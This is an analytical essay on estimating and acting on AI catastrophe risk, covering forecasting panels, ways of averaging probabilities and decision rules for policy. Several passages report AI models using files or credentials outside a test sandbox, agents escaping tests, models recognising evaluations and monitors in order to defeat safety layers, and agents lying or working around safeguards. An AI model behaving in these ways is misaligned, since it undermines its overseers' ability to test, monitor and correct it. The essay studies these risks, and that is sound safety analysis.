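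Loss of control is a different problem, because the defenders' AI may share the attacker's faults. Companies commonly use one advanced model to monitor another. If both come from the same training process, a flaw that makes one misbehave may also make the other overlook the misbehaviour. Vaid's experiments show that agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Balanced gains for attack and defence are therefore a much better reason to worry less about AI-assisted hacking by criminals than about AI systems that nobody controls.

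### What good behaviour shows about stronger models

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported that the company had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This large improvement between two models released in the same year suggests that developers can correct a specific fault once they have seen it.

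Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low" until the summer, then raised it to "low" after the hacking incidents made the company less certain. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a favorable rating, so its decision to raise the risk rating deserves some trust.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the judgment on several layers. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment in all situations would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm in any case. Such layers have the same weakness as Carlsmith's chain. If three layers each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail in one case in a thousand. But suppose that in 5% of cases a model can recognise both tests and monitors well enough to defeat every layer. The combined failure rate is then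 at least 5%, which is 50 times as high. The limits Anthropic lists for its analysis include the possibilities that test awareness is more common than expected and that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

Test awareness is already common. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside the model and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company hardly estimates how much better or worse this awareness makes the model behave.

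Test awareness alone probably does not explain why Mythos 5.2 broke out of the sandbox in only 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. As a rough calculation, if Mythos 5.2 never broke out when it suspected a test, and otherwise did so as often as Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test 92% of the time to reach 3.1%. Anthropic found that it did so 43% of the time, which would put its breakout rate at only 5.4% when it did not suspect a test. But the 43% comes from a different set of tests and leaves out suspicion that had no visible effect on a choice, so test awareness could explain more of the fall than this calculation allows.

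The value of a passed test depends on whether a dangerous model would have failed it. Suppose one model in ten has harmful aims, and a harmless model passes a set of tests 95% of the time. If a harmful model passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of harmful aims from 10% to 2.3%. If the harmful model knows how to behave during tests and also passes 95% of the time, the probability stays at 10%. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence about models too weak to hide their aims, and it loses value as models become more capable. Bad behaviour doesn't lose value in this way, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count it as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation.

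Current training does not always lead to disaster. Hundreds of millions of people use present models, which mostly do what their users want. But nobody knows whether the same methods will work on systems that surpass their supervisors. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving explains why he expects a "phase shift" at that point. While a model is below human level, people can usually tell whether its work is good and correct its mistakes. Above that level, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, and an error that people would have caught could pass from one generation to the next.

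### Irving's case that the evidence will come too late

Irving thinks there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He offers this as a rough number, to convey that several of the most basic disputes about AI's future remain open and that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He wants to pause AI development now because he expects these disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course.

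An open dispute doesn't by itself make the odds even. If two independent uncertainties each had an even chance of going badly, the risk of catastrophe would be 25% if it required both to go badly and 75% if either were enough. Irving's experience at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI gives his judgment weight, but Carlsmith estimated the risk at 5% and later at more than 10% while facing many of the same unknowns. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers draws a more modest conclusion. He says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and wants more people to think seriously about it.

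Irving's claim about timing depends on whether passing human level is a break with past progress or a continuation of it, not on the 50% figure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain responsibility in small steps, each of which would test the system before the next. Irving could accept this for systems whose work people can judge. He worries about systems whose work people can't judge, and the only full test of such a system is to build it and rely on it.

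Researchers can partly test whether humans could supervise a superintelligence well before anyone builds one. They can have non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and then ask experts to grade the result, as Cotra proposed in 2021. If the non-experts repeatedly missed serious errors, the case that advanced AI poses little danger would be weaker. Success would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might behave differently when no expert could check its work.

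## Combining arrival and danger into one estimate

The chance that AGI arrives by a given date can be multiplied by a single estimate of its danger only if AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Early arrival leaves less time for safety research, new laws and learning from small failures, so an early AGI may well be more dangerous than a late one.

Ignoring how danger depends on when AGI arrives can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive this century and has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, with a danger of 10% if it arrives by then and 4% if it arrives later. Multiplying the 50% chance by the average danger of 7% gives a 3.5% risk by 2040, but the correct figure is 5%, because the danger from an AGI that arrives by then is 10%.

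### Speed and danger in the LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about this link in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

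| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

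The fivefold difference by 2100 partly reflects whether and when AGI arrives. In the rapid scenario, something like AGI exists by 2030, so the 10% is close to an estimate of the danger if AGI arrives. In the slow scenario, AGI might come decades later or not at all. If it still had an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, the 2% would imply a 2.5% danger if it arrives, a quarter of the rapid figure. Arrival would explain the whole difference only if AGI had a 20% chance of arriving this century in the slow scenario. A few weeks earlier, LEAP's experts had given AGI an 80% chance by 2100 without assuming slow progress, so most of the difference probably comes from danger.

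That doesn't prove that speed itself causes the danger. Rapid progress may be more likely when companies race and governments leave them alone, and those conditions could be dangerous at any speed. Slowing AI down without changing anything else might then reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five.

The experts also did not expect disaster to follow quickly once AI matched the best humans. Even in the rapid scenario, only one of the ten percentage points falls before 2030, and five fall after 2050.

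A rough overall estimate mixes the two scenarios. If p is the chance of rapid progress, the risk by 2100 in per cent is

risk = 10p + 2(1 − p)

The risk is 3.6% if p is 0.2 and 6.8% if p is 0.6. The formula leaves out the panel's middle scenario, which could change the result a good deal. If, for illustration, the chances were 20% for rapid progress, 50% for middling progress and 30% for slow progress, and middling progress carried a 5% risk, the total risk would be 5.1% instead of 3.6%.

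Combining the median estimates for each scenario also doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' overall estimates. Suppose three experts put the risk under slow progress at 0.1%, 2% and 5%, and under rapid progress at 10%, 3% and 40%. The medians are 2% and 10%, which average to 6% when p is one half. But averaging each expert's two estimates gives about 5%, 2.5% and 22.5%, with a median of about 5%. Real experts would also disagree about p, and those who expect rapid progress may also be the ones who think it dangerous.

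LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, even under a definition that excluded physical work. Their p for 2030 was therefore presumably well below 0.2, which puts their overall estimate between 2% and 3.6%. A reader who finds the AI Futures Project more convincing might choose 0.6, which triples the chance of rapid progress but less than doubles the risk, from 3.6% to 6.8%. The estimate stays between 2% and 10% for any value of p, so anyone whose estimate falls outside that range disagrees with the median expert about danger, whatever they think about when AGI will arrive.

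Many individual experts disagree with the median forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. So even if a government could identify the best expert on the panel, much of the uncertainty would remain.

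The panel also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. The risk from other causes is roughly 5% in both cases, so the experts apparently did not expect rapid AI progress to protect people much from pandemics or nuclear war.

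### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

Three years earlier, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. The participants disagreed about the danger far more than LEAP experts typically do. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project.

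Eleven participants were "concerned" and eleven were "sceptical". The concerned participants were experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the results show how far apart informed people can be but not how common each view is.

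In this project, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project's full account by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These figures cover fewer outcomes than Carlsmith's estimate does, because they exclude a future in which billions of people live on under AI systems they can't control.

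Even the small change in estimates owed little to debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The disagreement persisted even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

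The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

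A crux can have a small expected effect even when one possible answer would change a forecast greatly. The sceptics said that a positive finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave that finding only about a 1% chance. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. A negative finding, which the sceptics consider about 99% likely, would therefore lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%, so they expect to learn almost nothing from the question.

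The escapes by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are relevant to this crux but don't clearly settle it, because escaping a test is much easier than surviving determined attempts at a shutdown. The crux is also loosely worded. An AI might count as able to avoid shutdown if it can rent computers from several cloud companies, or only if it can break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

The two groups would mostly change their minds over different questions. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and about whether major powers would go to war, since a war might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, though often debated, would do little to change either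 group's mind.

### Timing or danger

The two groups' forecasts of whether AGI, in the usual sense, will arrive explain none of the gap between their risk estimates. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of arrival gives the risk if such AI arrives, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

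The groups did disagree about when AI would later displace humans as the main force that determines the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some participants might have welcomed such a change, but anyone who expects it to take four centuries has little reason to fear an AI takeover before 2100.

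The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were close. The concerned group put a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, on a set of bad outcomes that included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being caused by AI. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, concluded that the sceptics did not trust things to go well and mainly thought things would take longer to go badly.

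Timing can explain only part of the gap, however. The longer-term question covered milder outcomes as well as more years, and either change would bring the groups' estimates closer. A rough calculation partly separates the two effects. If the chance of displacement is the same every year, a median date of 2450 implies about a 12% chance by 2100 and an 80% chance within a thousand years. If displacement is also equally dangerous whenever it comes, the sceptics' 30% over the millennium implies about 4.5% by 2100.

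Late displacement could therefore bring the concerned group's 20% down to about 4.5%. The sceptics' figure was 0.12%, almost 40 times lower. The rest of the gap must come from the narrower definition of catastrophe and from a belief that AI will be less dangerous this century. Consistent with this, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups differed over how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

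In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, the scale of the disaster also seemed to affect how much experts and superforecasters disagreed. Experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and superforecasters gave 1%, a sixfold difference. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a short period, the figures were 20% and 9%, only about a twofold difference, so much of the dispute is evidently about whether a catastrophe would leave survivors.

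These differences stem from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Neither starting point is a forecast about the next few years, which helps explain why nobody found a question for 2030 that would settle the disagreement.

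### How to average 20% and 0.12%

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of the two groups' estimates is 10.06%. Another method averages odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product:

- 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
- 0.12% is odds of 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012.
- √(0.25 × 0.0012) is about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

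The same two opinions therefore give a risk of 10% or 1.7%, depending on the method.

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one group has the correct probability but has no idea which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, so overall it is 10.06%. This is also the figure to use when calculating expected deaths. Its drawback is that the sceptics' estimate barely affects it. If they lowered their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the average would still be about 10%.

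The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to extremely confident forecasts. That makes sense if a forecaster who says 0.12% knows something that others don't, and the method has often scored better than the ordinary average on large collections of questions with known answers. But those questions concern events that forecasters could check within a few years. Here, cutting the sceptics' estimate a hundredfold would lower the geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.17%, although hardly any evidence could distinguish a risk of 1 in 800 from one of 1 in 80,000.

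Equal weights are a choice too. If w is the chance that the concerned group is right, the risk is 20w + 0.12(1 − w) per cent. This gives 2.1% when w is 0.1, and 1.7%, the geometric mean, when w is about 0.08. Adopting the geometric mean therefore amounts to giving the concerned group about a one-in-12 chance of being right. A person may have good reasons for that, but should state them rather than rely on a formula.

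An analyst should also multiply each forecaster's arrival and danger estimates together before averaging across forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and a danger of 25%, while another gives 10% and 1%. Their risk estimates are 20% and 0.1%, which average about 10%. Averaging arrival and danger separately gives 45% and 13%, and their product is under 6%. The second method is wrong here because it pairs each forecaster's view of arrival with the other's view of danger.

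### Are low-risk worlds more common?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, estimates a much lower risk than most people who study the subject do. Its author, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for the steps in Carlsmith's chain, adapted to the risk from an out-of-control AGI once somebody has invented one.

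The author then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The geometric mean of the odds gave a headline risk of 1.6%.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, one low answer can make the whole estimate low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% would not raise it. Six steps at 60% would give 4.7%. When people's answers vary widely, a long chain will often contain at least one very low number, so most of the simulated risks fall below their average.

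The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as the overall risk. If the simulated worlds cover the possibilities and are equally likely, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the risks in those worlds, which *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* puts at 9.65%. The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when the author, replying to a reader, recalculated it without the most extreme ones. Almost every respondent had put the risk above 1.6%, so the figure is a poor summary of the group's opinion.

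Random mixing also separates answers that came from the same respondent. Ten respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and five of them gave two or more, which the author acknowledges is more clustering than chance would produce. Some people doubt several steps, while others accept nearly all of them. Mixing spreads the doubters' low answers across the simulations, which lowers many combined probabilities that would otherwise have stayed high.

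A deeper problem is that the "worlds" are random combinations of respondents' opinions. One respondent may think humanity's survival depends on something like a coin toss. Another may think that controlling AI is either easy or almost impossible, with equal probability. Both would answer 50%, but only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. The survey answers don't show which view a respondent holds, so the finding that half of worlds have a risk below 3% is weak evidence about what the real world is like.

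The essay's practical point holds despite these objections. The essay compares AI to a house that appears to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that an electrician named Smith wired some of the houses in the area, and that Smith's houses have a 50% chance of fire while the others have a 1% chance. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. More than four in five are therefore fairly safe, but an owner who doesn't know who did the wiring still faces a 10% chance of fire and should pay for insurance accordingly. Finding out would be valuable, because the owner could relax if someone else did the wiring and should rewire or sell if Smith did.

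The most useful thing to find out about AI may be whether people could contain a system that had begun to seize power. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that such a system would go on to disempower nearly everyone, compared with 57% among all 42 respondents. The gap at this step accounts for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

### Whether policy should rely on these probabilities

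There are good reasons for the position Narayanan and Kapoor took in the title of their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. No AGI has yet existed, so nobody can count how often one causes a catastrophe. After eight weeks of joint work, two well-informed groups still gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 160, and the choice of which average to use can alone change the combined estimate sixfold. Karger admits that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Observing what happens will not quickly settle the disagreement either, because both groups expect most years to pass without a catastrophe.

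In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) accepts more of this position than most people who share her worries. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger. But she compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good evidence, because people are biased and need rules that everyone can check. She thinks that if governments relaxed their demand for scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

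She objects that science may be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, roughly 80 years before a scientific consensus emerged. AI leaves researchers much less time and changes while they are still measuring it. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. With tools from late 2025, the trial design stopped working because programmers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI.

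Cotra still thinks a consensus strong enough to support technical standards might form in time. People have already built AI agents, connected them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, so researchers no longer have to speculate about whether this will happen. There are also thousands of public examples of agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards. She argues that because AI improves so fast, the evidence can accumulate quickly too.

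Her answer replaces the disputed probabilities with demonstrations that people can accept whatever their starting point. She therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less about what should count in policy than about whether enough evidence will arrive before the danger does. The adversarial collaboration partly supports her, because the sceptics said real demonstrations would shift their views when theory did not. But it is also discouraging, because answering one of the best questions anyone found would close only a twentieth of the gap between the two sides by 2030. Several findings together might close more of it, but Forecasting Research Institute researchers couldn't add up the effects because they did not know how closely the questions were related.

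Discarding the numbers altogether has a drawback that the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, people who make decisions about complex subjects rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. A minister who spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the risk were tiny or the spending useless. Critics can at least dispute an estimate if it is published.

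The harm an unreliable estimate does depends on how it is used. Setting a budget by the difference between 1.7% and 2.1% would be reckless. Comparing estimates from the same people is safer, because an expert who exaggerates every risk by half will still get the ratio between the risks under slow and rapid progress right. Forecasts can also be useful without an exact probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* suggests that policymakers gain more from learning which events would precede a catastrophe and which scenarios to avoid than from the details of competing estimates. Some of the sceptics would not have wanted their low estimates to justify inaction; one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

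### Whether accuracy about capabilities earns trust about danger

Cotra lists successful predictions among the things that help scientists agree. Forecasters who expected fast progress have lately predicted capabilities more accurately than those who didn't, so it is natural to trust them more about danger too. Most of the short-range questions in the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, which will partly test the two groups' views. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much the more accurate group should then be trusted about 2100.

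In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction but often agreed about near-term AI developments. Where they agreed, the results can't show whose view of extinction is better, because both groups were equally right or wrong.

Better capability forecasts can legitimately change the estimate of risk by changing the estimated chance of rapid progress, p. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came 14 years before that deadline. This is a reason to raise p, but it gives no direct reason to change the 10% risk that the experts attached to rapid progress. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 would increase the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%.

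However, the sceptics' low estimate of danger rested partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption keeps failing for AI capabilities, that is an indirect reason to trust it less in forecasts of catastrophe. The effect should be modest, because society may adapt slowly even when technology doesn't, and Kokotajlo's early scenario was much more accurate about technology than about its social effects.

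Forecasts of actual harm would be a better test than mathematics scores, and LEAP collected several. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. Both expert groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035.

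Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be tested sooner. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. A forecaster who correctly predicts both the speed of AI progress and the losses will have shown some understanding of how capability leads to harm and how well defenders respond. That is more relevant to the disputed question than predicting the results of a mathematics contest, although fraud is still very different from extinction.

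## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

A government can't wait for experts to settle whether the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is closer to 20% or 0.12%, because doing nothing in the meantime is also a choice. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for such cases. Only some of them require probabilities, and different rules can lead to opposite policies even when the facts are the same.

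### Three policies in four futures

The losses in this table are invented to make the rules easier to compare. Higher numbers are worse, and 100 is the loss if a dangerous AGI arrives soon and nobody has added precautions.

| Illustrative losses | Soon, dangerous | Soon, benign | Late, dangerous | Late, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added precaution | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Graduated safeguards | 50 | 5 | 20 | 3 |
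| Long moratorium | 20 | 40 | 25 | 30 |

In this example, a dangerous future is one in which AGI would cause a catastrophe if governments added no precautions. Graduated safeguards are tests, monitoring and security rules that become stricter as AI becomes more capable. They halve the loss in both dangerous futures and cause a small loss in the benign ones. A long moratorium protects best against an early danger, but people lose years of medical and economic progress. The table shows a smaller loss for late danger than for early danger, on the assumption that people will have learned something by then.

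### Expected value

A policy's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each possible future, each multiplied by the probability of that future. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the mathematician Abraham Wald regarded the procedure with the lowest expected loss as best if the decision maker knows the probabilities in advance.

Suppose the four futures, in the order of the table, have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The expected losses are:

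- No added precaution: 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 28
- Graduated safeguards: 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 3 = 16.2
- Long moratorium: 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.4 × 30 = 29

Safeguards are clearly best here, but other probabilities favour each of the other policies.

| Probabilities | No added precaution | Graduated safeguards | Long moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
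| Sceptical (0.02, 0.38, 0.02, 0.58) | **2.8** | 5.0 | 33.5 |
| Mixed (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | 28 | **16.2** | 29 |
| Alarmed (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) | 68 | 34.8 | **24** |

The date of arrival has little effect on the choice between safeguards and no added precaution. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive soon and has a probability d of being dangerous. Safeguards reduce losses by 50 if it is dangerous and increase them by 5 if it isn't, so they are worth having when 50d > 5(1 − d), or when d is above 9%. If AGI is certain to arrive late, the threshold is 13%. The date matters much more when choosing between a moratorium and safeguards. If AGI is certain to arrive soon, a moratorium is better when d is above 54%. If AGI is certain to arrive late, safeguards are better at any value of d, because a moratorium leads to higher losses whether or not AGI is dangerous.

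These results depend heavily on how well the safeguards work and how bad the catastrophe is. With the mixed probabilities, safeguards are worth adopting even if they prevent only 8% of the loss in the dangerous futures. With the sceptical probabilities, even perfect safeguards would not be worth adopting, because they would prevent 2.8 in expected loss but add 3.6. If every loss in the two dangerous columns were more than 2.6 times as large, however, safeguards would be the better choice even with the sceptical probabilities.

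The choice of policy also depends on discounting, the usual practice in economics of counting a future loss for less than a present one. At a rate of 5% a year, a loss in 2060 counts for about a fifth of the same loss today. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner, 2004) repeats an example in which, at the same rate, losing all the real estate in Denmark 500 years from now, worth about $238 billion, counts for $6 today. An analyst who discounts in this way will find a late AGI reassuring however dangerous it is, because of a judgment about how much future people matter rather than evidence about AI.

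Under expected value, a gamble is also as good as a sure thing with the same average. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) gives the example of a student choosing between a 10% chance of a musical career worth 10 and a 99% chance of a legal career worth 1. Music has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99, yet a cautious student could reasonably choose law. Buchak's rule lets cautious people give the better outcomes less weight than their probability, for example p² instead of p. Music is then worth 0.1 and law 0.98.

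If AGI is certain to arrive soon, this weighting lowers the danger at which safeguards become worthwhile from 9% to just under 5%. Buchak argues that people who choose for others without knowing their attitude to risk should presume that those others are as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. She applies this to climate policy, which affects people nobody can ask, and the argument also applies to AI. Her rule gives good outcomes less weight but always some, so the benefits of AI still count.

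### Maximin and minimax regret

A decision maker with no probabilities can compare the worst case under each policy. When the probabilities are unknown or don't exist, Wald thought it generally reasonable to choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Writers on precaution call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum payoff. The worst losses in the table are 100 with no added precaution, 50 with safeguards and 40 with a moratorium, so the moratorium is the maximin choice.

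That result comes from only three of the table's twelve numbers. If a moratorium's loss in the soon-benign future were 51 instead of 40, maximin would favour safeguards. But raising its loss in the late-benign future from 30 to 40 would not change the choice, even if that future were almost certain.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considered this form of the rule untenable. He imagined a man who wonders whether his ladder is defective. A new ladder costs 1, a fall would mean a loss of 10, and the old ladder, if sound, will do a job worth 1. If the man looks only at the worst case, he throws the ladder away "no matter what tests tend to show that it is sound". A government that follows maximin would likewise keep the moratorium on AI however good its test results were, unless they completely ruled out early danger.

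Savage preferred to compare each result with the best one the person could have achieved in the same circumstances. He called the difference "loss", but most later writers call it regret. If AGI arrives soon and is dangerous, the best available result is 20, so adding no precaution has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80. Under minimax regret, one chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Illustrative regrets | Soon, dangerous | Soon, benign | Late, dangerous | Late, benign | Largest |
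|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added precaution | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Graduated safeguards | 30 | 5 | 0 | 3 | **30** |
| Long moratorium | 0 | 40 | 5 | 30 | 40 |

Safeguards win because they are never far from the best choice. Unlike maximin, this rule counts the benefits people lose through needless precautions.

Minimax regret still ignores much of what people know. Savage considered an even bet on whether the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. The rule requires a coin toss to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone would have thought it sound to bet against obsolescence. He defended the rule only for cases in which the probabilities are vague and the largest regret is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. In the AI example, the largest regret is 30 for safeguards, which is much smaller than the 80 for no added precaution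 but not much smaller than the 40 for a moratorium. His defence therefore gives stronger support for choosing safeguards over no added precaution than for choosing them over a moratorium.

The result can also depend on an option nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a permanent worldwide ban to the list, with a loss of 0 in the soon-dangerous future and 90 in the others. The lowest possible loss in the soon-dangerous future is now 0, so the largest regret of safeguards rises to 50, while the moratorium's stays at 40. The ban is not chosen because its largest regret is 90, but adding it changes the choice from safeguards to the moratorium.

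Neither rule avoids probabilities entirely. Wald showed that, under general conditions, the minimax choice is also the best choice for someone who holds the least favourable probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for acting this pessimistically. A person may be unable to assign precise probabilities to the outcomes, or may care more about the worse ones. If forecasts of AI risk became reliable, the first reason would no longer apply, but a cautious person could still give extra weight to disaster.

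### Robust decision making

Planners usually know something about the probabilities, but seldom know them exactly. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for this situation at RAND and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They look for a policy that would do reasonably well in a wide range of plausible futures, even if it would not be the best policy in any one of them.

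The analyst starts with a proposed policy and simulates it on a computer under a very large number of assumptions. The analyst then searches the results for conditions in which the policy does badly compared with its rivals, changes the policy to deal with them, and tests it again. Finally, decision makers see which weaknesses remain and judge whether they can accept them. They need to agree on probabilities only where the remaining choice depends on those probabilities.

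The three sets of probabilities above allow a very small version of this test. The expected loss from safeguards is 2.2 more than that of the best policy with the sceptical set, equal to it with the mixed set, and 10.8 more with the alarmed set. Adding no precaution is as much as 44 worse than the best policy, and the moratorium as much as 31 worse. Safeguards are therefore the most robust choice, but their weakness in this test is that they leave a loss of 50 if danger comes early. A planner would next look for a version of them that a government could tighten quickly.

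Which policy looks best depends partly on which assumptions the analyst judges worth testing. Adding no precaution looks less bad if the alarmed set isn't credible, and it is the best policy if only the sceptical set is credible. A planner who includes every conceivable future may find that no policy does well in all of them.

Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They think that planning for the hardest scenarios often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones. They add that two people who accept the same forecast can still reasonably choose different policies, because they have different aims, budgets and tolerance for risk.

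### Weak and strong precaution

Many environmental laws and treaties rely on a precautionary principle instead of a formal decision rule. In the weak form, as in the Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. The strong form treats a possible harm as a reason to act. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) held that an activity "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand its possible harms. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that strong versions may also apply to harm that is neither serious nor irreversible.

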